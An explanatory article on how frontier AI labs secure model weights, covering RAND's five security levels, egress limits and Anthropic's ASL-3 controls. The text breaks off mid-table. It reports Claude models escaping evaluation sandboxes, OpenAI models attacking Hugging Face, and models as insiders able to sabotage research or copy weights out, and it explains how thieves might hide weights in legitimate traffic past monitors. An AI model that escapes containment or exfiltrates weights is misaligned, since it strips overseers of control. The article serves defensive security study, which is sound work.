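# How AI labs' security teams protect frontier models that keep changing

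## What a lab's security team protects, and why it keeps changing

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies, usually called labs, build such models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts. Yet the finished model is a set of numbers that a thief could copy. Labs employ security teams to protect those numbers and much else. Much of the work would be familiar to a bank's security staff, but the pace is unusual. Within a few weeks a lab may train a new model, open a new computing cluster or give its AI agents access to more of its own systems, and any of these steps can undo a defence that worked the month before.

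### The job and who holds it

A chief information security officer, or CISO, usually leads a lab's security team. Jason Clinton, who held that post at Anthropic, described the job to VentureBeat in 2023, when the company had roughly 300 employees. He ran a small team that covered everything from data security to physical security, and he was one of three senior leaders who reported to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He spent almost half his time protecting one terabyte-sized file, which held the weights of the company's Claude model. Clinton said the systems around the file kept changing as new chips and clusters arrived each month, so that "what was true a month ago has completely changed".

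The Stack reported that Anthropic has since hired Vitaly Gudanets, previously CISO at Netflix, for the post, and that Clinton has stayed on as his deputy. Gudanets had spent over a decade at Google before Netflix, according to Hill in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. The reporting line has probably changed too, because Anthropic gave Rahul Patil the whole engineering organisation, including computing infrastructure and security, when it appointed him chief technology officer. That would put the security chief one step further from Amodei than Clinton was in 2023. The work remains broad. A 2026 speaker biography of Clinton from the software company Databricks lists detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT.

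At OpenAI, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development and is not part of the security department, recently took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). In August 2026 he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure, which only someone with authority over those engineers could do. Google divides the responsibility differently. Chris Betz, whom Poireault interviewed in July for *Google Cloud's New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses* (2026), is the new security chief of Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other organisations. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a separate part of the company, so Betz is not Gudanets's direct counterpart.

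### What there is to steal

*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, lists weights, algorithmic insights, code, product plans, and customers' data and identities among the things a lab has to protect. The security team must also protect the lab's computers and any models it has not yet released.

| Asset | What it is | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
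| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | The ability to run the model |
| Algorithmic insights | The techniques and design knowledge that let a lab build better models, held in code, documents and people's heads | A shorter route to a comparable model |
| Research cluster | The networked computers on which a lab trains and tests models before release | Computing power, and a position close to the weights |
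| Unreleased models | Models in internal use or under test | Abilities that nobody outside the lab has yet |
| Customer data | Names, conversations and files | Material for fraud or espionage |

These assets differ greatly in how easily they leak. An employee can remember an algorithmic insight and pass it on in a sentence or two, and people change employers often. Weights are large files, and Brundage points out that almost nobody needs to handle them directly, since researchers and customers can send questions to a model without doing so. That makes exfiltration, the movement of data out of a protected system without permission, easier to obstruct. A lab can set an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave in a given time. To illustrate, a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so a thief would need 200 days to get it out under a cap of, say, ten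 gigabytes a day. But a lab with many customers has to let a lot of legitimate traffic through, and a patient thief could hide stolen data in it.

### Why a stolen copy matters

Customers normally reach a closed model through the lab's own service, which lets the lab watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a fault for everybody at once. The lab also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. If someone steals the weights and runs the model on other computers, the lab can no longer monitor its use or close the user's account. The thief can also train the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Researchers have demonstrated this on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

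The lab cannot recall or correct a stolen model file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that theft poses risks similar to those of open release, potentially without the mitigations a developer might apply before publishing a model. Thieves would also not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that a company does. Clinton said in 2023 that Anthropic worried about losing intellectual property, but worried much more about a powerful technology spreading to people who would misuse it.

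Some people doubted even then that the effort was worthwhile. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late", because open models were catching up and the knowledge of how to train them was already public. The evidence partly supports him. According to the 2026 report, the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the lead a thief gains from a stolen model soon runs out. But that lead consists of abilities that nobody outside the lab yet has, and the lab's next model renews it, so the file that most needs protection is always a recent one.

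A rival can also try distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. This requires no break-in, and the lab can hardly prevent it without making its product less useful. OpenAI announced on its *Security* news page on 30 September 2026 that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation, since the copy tends to fall short of the original, and he expects some attackers will still want the actual weights.

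As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing a leading AI company's model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although intruders had got into other systems at such companies, including Microsoft's e-mail. The weights of Meta's original Llama model spread across the internet in March 2023, but they were leaked from files Meta was sharing with approved researchers. The breaches that became public in 2026 have not added a confirmed case of theft. OpenAI has said that the shared code store its employees complained about does not contain model weights. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model, partly to guard its weights better, but that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage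 Allegations Swirl*).

The lack of publicly reported thefts is fairly weak evidence that none have happened, though. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and Brundage observes that a company that does notice may never tell the public.

### How ordinary security works

Security teams in most industries follow roughly the same procedure. They list their assets, then write a threat model, which describes who might want those assets and how an attacker would try to get them. They choose controls, which are measures meant to stop or slow an attacker, and then test whether those controls work.

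For a weight file, the list of what to protect has to include every machine that holds a copy. The threat model can be long. Researchers at the policy institute RAND found about 40 distinct ways to attack weights, including physical entry, stolen passwords and tampering with a supplier's product. The threat model also has to cover insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse access the lab gave them. A common control against insiders is two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve any sensitive action. Since any control may fail, teams aim for defence in depth, which means using several independent protections so that the failure of one does not expose the system.

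To test its security, a lab can hire specialists to break in, or pay outsiders who report flaws, which is called a bug bounty. Neither method will find every flaw. By definition, the tests have missed any zero-day, which is a software flaw that an attacker exploits before the people who could fix it know about it.

All of this takes time and depends on the system not changing much before the work is finished. A bank's payment system often changes little for years. At a lab, four kinds of change interfere with the work, though not all at the same step.

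### Four kinds of change

A security team's list of assets goes out of date when the lab creates a new model or copies an existing one. Labs use their best models internally for weeks or months before the public hears of them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce the model until 7 April. "Helpful-only" snapshots, versions without the usual safeguards, existed alongside the standard model. An inventory made in mid-February would have omitted this model, which Anthropic then declined to release generally because it could find and exploit zero-days on its own. The right level of protection may also be unclear at first. Some labs have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they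 have said they will apply stronger safeguards, but a new model is already on the research cluster by the time tests establish whether it has reached one.

New clusters, tools and staff usually disrupt existing security controls. A new cluster needs its own protections from the first day, and a new tool can widen access that looked narrow on paper. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He pleaded not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies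 need tighter limits on what employees can reach. If the allegation is right, the search tool matters as much as the access rules, because scattered documents are much less exposed when a person has to know where to look.

AI also makes attackers stronger, so a threat model goes out of date even if the lab changes nothing. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single large repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many unrelated projects. The repository's complexity may have deterred some intruders. AI agents can now sift through that much material, AsiaOne reported, which removes a protection that no one had designed and that probably appeared on no list of controls. OpenAI says it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access rules. Clinton anticipated part of this in 2023, when he predicted that companies would move from monthly to daily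 software repairs within a year or two. Hale (2026) reported in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* that OpenAI raised its bug bounties in November 2026 amid growing worry about AI-aided attacks.

Most recently, models have become able to attack the systems around them. Labs test models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what they can reach. They also let models act during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it according to its scores. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in a post on its *Security* page, three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from an evaluation environment and accessed real systems. The same month, OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). According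 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had warned executives months before OpenAI's models escaped that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time.

A threat model that lists only people leaves out the AI model as a possible attacker. Further testing, the usual remedy, carries its own risk because it gives the model an opportunity to attack. The model may also start with inside access. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, company code and model weights, and that models which automate research will need more of this access. They treat misbehaving models and malicious insiders as parallel threats, since either could sabotage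 research or copy the weights out.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some security improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would likely take years. A lab may go through several generations of models in that time. Testing can keep up with new models more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI announced another "security sprint", in which researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in its defences.

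### Defence doctrines

If particular controls go out of date in weeks, a security manager needs a more durable basis for choosing the next ones. A defence doctrine provides this basis. It is a general view of what to protect, against whom, in what order and at what cost. Security managers rarely use the term, but most of their decisions imply a doctrine. For example, the way Clinton divided his time in 2023 implied that the weights came first.

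Brundage's essay proposes concentrating on the weights of the most capable models, defending them even against states, and accepting that many algorithmic insights will leak. Under this approach, several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, and the cables would carry only approved kinds of traffic, in limited volumes. Guards would protect the building even if the chips were supposed to be tamper-proof, and well-funded testers would repeatedly attack the whole system. The main appeal of this approach is that the controls do not depend on which model is in the building. It is less useful to a lab whose advantage lies mainly in its methods, and it does not by itself stop a model from misusing access that it legitimately has.

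Other people base the level of protection on the attacker. RAND's five security levels, for instance, range from stopping amateurs to plausibly stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A lab can also base protection on what a model can do, and tighten it as the model becomes more dangerous.

How much a lab can tighten security depends partly on how much delay it can accept. Brundage thinks a measure that halved the speed of a company's research would be untenable while its competitors are only months behind, so companies tighten security bit by bit, as far as they think they can. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote more harshly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Anthropic is a partial counterexample, because Amodei postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, with a possible extension in January,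 to allow time for work on weight security and on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

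## RAND's five security levels: defining the problem by the attacker

A lab that plans its security around attackers has to decide which ones it wants to stop. A hobbyist and a foreign intelligence service might both want a copy of a model's weights, but stopping the intelligence service costs far more and slows research much more. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four co-authors proposed a common scale for this decision. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and listed the measures a lab would probably need to stop each class. They wanted to give security staff and policymakers a shared vocabulary, since a company's promise of robust security could otherwise mean almost anything. The scale covers only the theft of weights, not the theft of code or training data, sabotage of a model, or misuse by customers with ordinary access.

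### How the authors made the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security, and four more used to work at one. The rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats. Jason Clinton of Anthropic is named in the report's acknowledgments.

RAND's researchers then collected possible ways of stealing weights and looked for a real case of each. Where they found no public case, they kept a method if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret. Next they scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. The experts saw draft scores, objected to some and debated others in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, so RAND describes the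 published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than mathematical averages. The researchers developed the lists of defensive measures through similar rounds of consultation.

This is good evidence that the attacks exist, and reasonable evidence of what informed people thought of them in 2024. It doesn't show that a lab with all the measures for a given level would stop the matching attacker, because nobody built such a lab and attacked it. The scores are also more reliable for weak attackers than for strong ones. Experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, and about the two lowest levels of defence. Their views on the strongest attackers differed in ways a single score doesn't show. Some thought the third level would hold against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

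If the scores for states are wrong, they are probably too low. Many of the national security experts said the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about. The interests of those involved may also have influenced the report, though it is hard to say in which direction. Lab staff might prefer lists of measures their labs would accept. Lahav is chief executive of Irregular, a security company, and such companies gain when labs spend more on security.

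### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by their resources, which it calls operational capacity (OC), into five classes from OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. The last column below shows how many attack methods RAND estimated each class would have more than a 20 per cent chance of using successfully.

| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it | Methods, out of 38 |
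|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | 10 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 15 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | 29 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | SL4 | 37 |
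| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of public knowledge | SL5 | 38 |

Each attacker class can do everything the class below it can, and each security level includes all the measures of the level below. The biggest jump in the count comes at OC3, the first class whose attackers have either enough money for a long operation or insider access. RAND put insiders and criminal gangs in the same class because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

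RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so these operations are less unusual than they may sound. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart the class of attacker its level is defined by, but SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do so.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

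RAND sorts the 38 methods, which it calls attack vectors, into nine groups. The scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (a chance above 80 per cent).

| Group | Vectors | One example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and using a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misusing existing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
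| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A flaw in that system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | A less secure extra copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | A compromised service or piece of equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
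| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

For most methods, the experts imagined an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that a state has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a lab's weights. But the scores can also understate the risk, because each describes a single operation. Even a score of 1 does not guarantee safety, since ten independent attempts with a 10 per cent chance each would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time.

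Many of the attacks need little skill. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and the fix had been available for more than two years. Even amateurs score 3 for attacks on outdated software like this. Recruiting an employee takes more resources, but it is easier than people tend to assume, because the recruiter can lie about who is asking. In RAND's example, a spy could tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the theft would help slow it down.

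Extra copies of the weights are a particular problem for labs because researchers want them close to their experiments. A lab can defend its main cluster well and still have the model stolen from a forgotten server. RAND warns that strength against one group of attacks does not make up for weakness against another.

Nine of the methods score 1 for the three weaker classes and more than 1 for at least one class of state attacker, although the number in RAND's text is eight. They include training a spy to get hired by the lab and reading the faint signals that computers give off. RAND assigns a defence against an attack to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 for that attack, subject to adjustments the experts suggested.

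### What each level requires

SL1 is ordinary good practice. Staff have access only to what their role requires and log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The lab installs software updates within a few weeks. SL2 applies the basics everywhere. The lab keeps weights only on servers, records every sensitive interaction with them, and hires an accredited outside firm to try to break in. But SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

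At SL3 the security team assumes the attacker already has some unauthorised access, perhaps as an employee. The main remedy is to keep the weights in fewer places and let fewer people and programs access them. The lab also hardens the interfaces through which people use the weights, so that the weights are difficult to copy. An insider programme adds background checks, regular screening of people with access, and training in reporting worrying behaviour. Outside testing becomes much tougher because the testers receive employee logins and the system's design and code.

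At SL4, labs would no longer rely on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The most widely supported measure at this level is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is using it. Normally a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so anyone who controls the computer can copy them. Under RAND's proposal, a protected part of the chip would create the decryption key and never release it. Only audited code could run there, and it could return only the model's answers. Experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, but in mid-2024 the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical tampering.

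SL5 would keep weights on completely isolated networks, except in production, where tamper-proof hardware would hold them. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, a view that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since had to address.

RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at higher levels: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to work even if all the others have failed.

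### Moving one lab up the scale

A hypothetical lab has a two-terabyte, trillion-parameter model, like the one in the earlier egress example. It keeps copies on four clusters and a few researchers' laptops. The security chief believes the lab is at SL2 because it has good login security, a testing contract and guards at its data centres.

The copies on the laptops already rule that out. To reach SL2, the lab has to delete them, encrypt all other copies and keep the keys in a dedicated system. Researchers may still copy the weights between servers if the lab either prevents copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them.

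At SL3, researchers can no longer copy the model for a new experiment. The lab can keep separate copies for training, research and serving customers, but it must manage them centrally, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work. Several people, including a senior executive such as the CISO, must approve each copy, and RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make one.

Researchers also can no longer read the weights directly, which is probably the hardest change for them. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need that access. It offers three alternatives. Researchers can use a small set of functions that the security team has checked, run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out, or work freely in a sealed room that has no network connection and that no electronic device may enter or leave.

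For the second option, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month and a fixed number of accounts, for example 50. A thief would not need the full two terabytes, because a model often still works well after compression to four bits per parameter, which would shrink this one to 500 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to steal the compressed model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. The limit on accounts therefore matters as much as the quota, and so does detecting the theft within those ten months.

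RAND's SL3 also affects how a lab is organised. It calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is larger, and two-party authorisation for changes to sensitive code.

To reach SL4, the lab has to rebuild parts of its data centres. It moves the weights into physically separate installations. These connect to the outside world only through simple, specialised hardware that cannot execute arbitrary code. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could offer this. Staff keep phones and laptops away from the installations. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience with state hackers, and it can veto product decisions that would weaken security.

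The egress limit now applies to all traffic, and the hardware enforces it. RAND suggests, for example, that the data leaving an installation in a year should total no more than 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For this lab that is 100 gigabytes, so stealing even the compressed copy would take five years. But 100 gigabytes a year is only about 270 megabytes a day, or roughly 45 million words of plain text. An installation serving a million customers could send each one 45 words a day. The lab could spread its customers over many installations, but a thief inside several of them could collect different parts of the model at once.

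Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would do little good and severely harm legitimate use. RAND says the right threshold needs more research. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) instead proposes working toward SL4 by checking the model's outputs for signs that someone is hiding weights in them. Its stated aim is to make a covert theft take days or years rather than minutes or hours.

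### Where the leading labs stand

No lab has a public, independently verified security level, and the available estimates are vague. In 2024 RAND listed eight urgent measures that frontier labs had not yet fully adopted, including centralising copies of the weights, cutting the number of people with access and running insider-threat programmes. These are mostly SL3 measures, although RAND calls centralisation critical for SL2 as well. RAND thought labs could adopt most of the eight within about a year if they made it a priority. It inspected no systems, so it presumably relied on what interviewees said.

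In a talk on data-centre security, given after RAND's report and published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A lab that does so falls short of SL2, regardless of its other defences. Thiergart also gave a personal estimate of where labs stood, but stressed that nobody states this publicly.

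RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), extends the scale to a lab's know-how and is slightly more optimistic. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. They drew on a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, again without inspecting anyone's systems.

This evidence suggests that in 2024 and 2025 the leading labs had most of SL2 and some of SL3, though they differed in ways outsiders cannot see. Labs have spent heavily on security since then, so the estimate may be too low for some now. But a lab's security is limited by its weakest measure, so a lab that has bought advanced hardware but lost track of copies of its models has not really moved up a level.

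### A fixed scale and stronger attackers

RAND defines attackers by the people, time and money they have. These definitions can stay the same for decades, even though what an attacker can do with $1,000 changes from year to year.

RAND has measured how quickly AI is making hacking easier for novices. In an earlier study, its researchers gave novices and technically skilled people the chatbots of August 2025 and up to eight hours for a set of hacking exercises. Almost nobody solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each exercise in under an hour, with instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The whole set cost less than $20, which is under 2% of the $1,000 that an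 OC1 attacker can spend over several days.

The exercises had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond, and defenders have AI too, so a lab with a competent security team is a much harder target than the systems in the exercises. Still, Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already break into many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. At SL2, RAND allows a lab 21 days to install security updates on its production systems. That was sensible when writing an attack for a newly announced flaw took skill, but it looks generous if an agent can write one on demand.

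Under RAND's rule for placing measures, an update would move defences to lower levels as attackers' scores rise. Amateurs score 1 for finding a zero-day, so defences against that attack begin at SL2. If AI raises the score to 2, they belong in SL1. Large-scale access to zero-days scores 1 for OC2 and 2 for OC3, and a similar change would move those defences from SL3 to SL2. A lab that completed the SL2 list in 2024 and then stopped would become less and less likely to keep out the attackers SL2 is meant to stop, even though its own systems had not got worse.

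*Securing AI Model Weights* anticipated some of this, warning that its scores estimated feasibility at the time, that unknown attacks surely existed, and that its lists would need corrections. It also marked seven methods whose nature could change very rapidly, namely tricking employees, guessing passwords and the five attacks specific to AI. It did not mark the exploitation of software flaws, where AI agents have since made attackers much stronger.

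So far RAND has revised the scale only lightly. A new version in June 2024 corrected the formatting and added acknowledgements and some appendix material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the five attacker classes and their budgets unchanged. They rename the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from the new levels for know-how. They say the new framework builds on the old one and does not replace it.

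A misbehaving model doesn't fit the scale well, because RAND assumes that an insider has good access but much less expertise than a professional gang. A model that works inside the research cluster may have an employee's access and also be able to find zero-days, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Background checks and the threat of prosecution would not stop a model, but some other measures would help. An egress limit works the same way whoever is sending the data, and SL4 includes a test in which software inside the protected installation tries to copy itself out.

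A lab can keep the scale useful by adopting its goals and principles without its lists of specific measures. Google DeepMind explicitly does this in its safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company recommends security "generally aligned" with RAND's SL2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research, provided the whole industry does the same. Without a fixed list, the company can replace a control as soon as attackers can defeat it, but outsiders have nothing specific to check the company against, and the review calls the wording vague.

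## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard: tying security to what a model can do

A lab can use RAND's scale to work out what it would take to stop each class of attacker, but not to decide when it needs that protection. Some companies base the timing on what their models can do. A stolen model is more dangerous if it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, so these companies promise stronger security once their models gain that ability.

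Anthropic made an early promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of safeguards for increasingly capable models. ASL-3 was stricter than the baseline, ASL-2. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

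This approach saves a lab the cost of heavy security for models that do not need it, and lets the security team know in advance what it will have to build. But it works only if the lab notices a dangerous ability in time and already has the controls ready.

### The activation in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The level has a deployment standard, meant to stop customers from misusing the model, and a security standard, meant to stop people from stealing its weights. A model reaches the relevant capability threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

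Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the decision as a precaution. The company's previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was well below the threshold but had improved on tests that stand in for parts of the work of making a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next leading model whether or not the model needed it. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Under the RSP, a model needs the higher level if it reaches the threshold or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic released Opus 4 while still testing it, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if the results allowed.

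Anthropic was sensible to apply ASL-3 before slow tests could settle whether the model needed it. If the company had waited for proof, the model's weights could have had weaker protection for months. If the precaution had proved unnecessary, Anthropic would have lost some money and convenience, and it later judged the burden of ASL-3 reasonable. Acting before the need is proven would be much harder if the next level required rebuilding data centres.

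### Who ASL-3 is meant to stop

The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's list of these attackers includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known techniques.

The ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, or by about ten other groups that have state-like resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. Anthropic excludes them because it expects the model to add little to what they can already do. That is plausible for a model whose main danger is helping beginners, but less convincing for one that is also useful for hacking or AI research, because a state would gain from those abilities too.

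Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a group that includes anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. Despite the similar name, RAND's SL3 is stricter on insiders because it covers employees with access.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that it had activated the standard. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that weapons risk comes mainly from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards) than through theft. The second is that few employees could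 steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. The first reason overlooks that a single employee could give everyone an unguarded model by putting the weights on the internet. The timing also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic corrected a badly drawn requirement or lowered one that it would otherwise have failed to meet.

### The main controls

Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3, many of them ordinary good practice. At the time, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles.

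An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Two-party authorisation makes a stolen account much less useful, since the thief also has to deceive or control somebody else. It should also hinder a dishonest employee, although Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 protects against employees who can request such access.

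Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff computers, a measure called binary allowlisting. If an employee opens an infected attachment, this stops the attachment from starting an unknown program. Anthropic claims only that the measure and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". A skilled intruder can often do harm with programs already on the approved list, such as a web browser.

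Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing sensitive code. Some changes need extra reviewers, and each change carries a cryptographic signature that shows who made it. Claude helps review routine changes so engineers don't have to wait. This made sense when the threat model consisted of people, but it lets a model influence code that may later have to contain it.

By February 2026, Anthropic reported that it also required people with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Its systems rejected requests for sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so an intruder there could not perform them with stolen credentials alone. Anthropic acknowledged that stopping nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders would take more investment than it had made so far.

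### How an egress limit buys time

The company called its egress limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures. Under such a limit, the time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the rate at which the thief can send it. One terabyte (a trillion bytes) sent at 100 megabytes a second takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. The table below also shows two slower rates. The third column assumes the four-bit compression described earlier, which leaves a quarter of the data. The last column is a rough estimate of how many customers could receive answers at once under the same limit, assuming each receives 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second at four bytes per token.

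| Limit | Time to remove one terabyte | Time after compression | Customers answered at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes | 250,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days | 2,500 |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months | 25 |

A limit on transfer speed only slows a theft, giving the security team time to notice it, and compression cuts that time by three quarters. At one megabyte a second, a team that investigates unusual traffic within a week would catch a thief who copies the full file but miss one who compresses it first. The team therefore has to base the limit on the smallest copy still worth stealing. Larger models take longer to copy, which helps the defender, and Anthropic described its weights in 2026 as "multi-terabyte".

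The last column shows why a lab cannot just choose the slowest rate. A cluster used only for research can work under a tight limit if researchers do not need to move large files out of it. But a cluster that answers a million customers at once sends out about 400 megabytes of legitimate traffic a second. A 1 per cent rise in that traffic would set off few alarms, and a thief who hid the weights in it could take out four megabytes a second and remove the compressed terabyte in about 17 hours.

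One remedy is to keep the weights behind a gateway that passes only text to customers, and to put a very low limit on all other connections. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as answers, so the lab needs a way to check that the answers are real. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype, running on its live service, that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all internal traffic that carries model outputs, and this caught one harmless glitch. That shows the checks can detect an irregularity, but not yet how well they would work against someone trying to evade them.

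Anthropic gave no figures for its limits in 2025, so outsiders cannot place them in the table. It did report that setting a limit, whatever the rate, made suspicious traffic easier to spot, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. The company expected to lower the limits over time and thought it might eventually need networks with no outside connection. The SL5 Standard would go further and enforce bandwidth limits physically.

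### What later versions kept and dropped

Anthropic has rewritten the RSP twice and amended it several times. The changes that matter most for security are these:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left later levels largely open |
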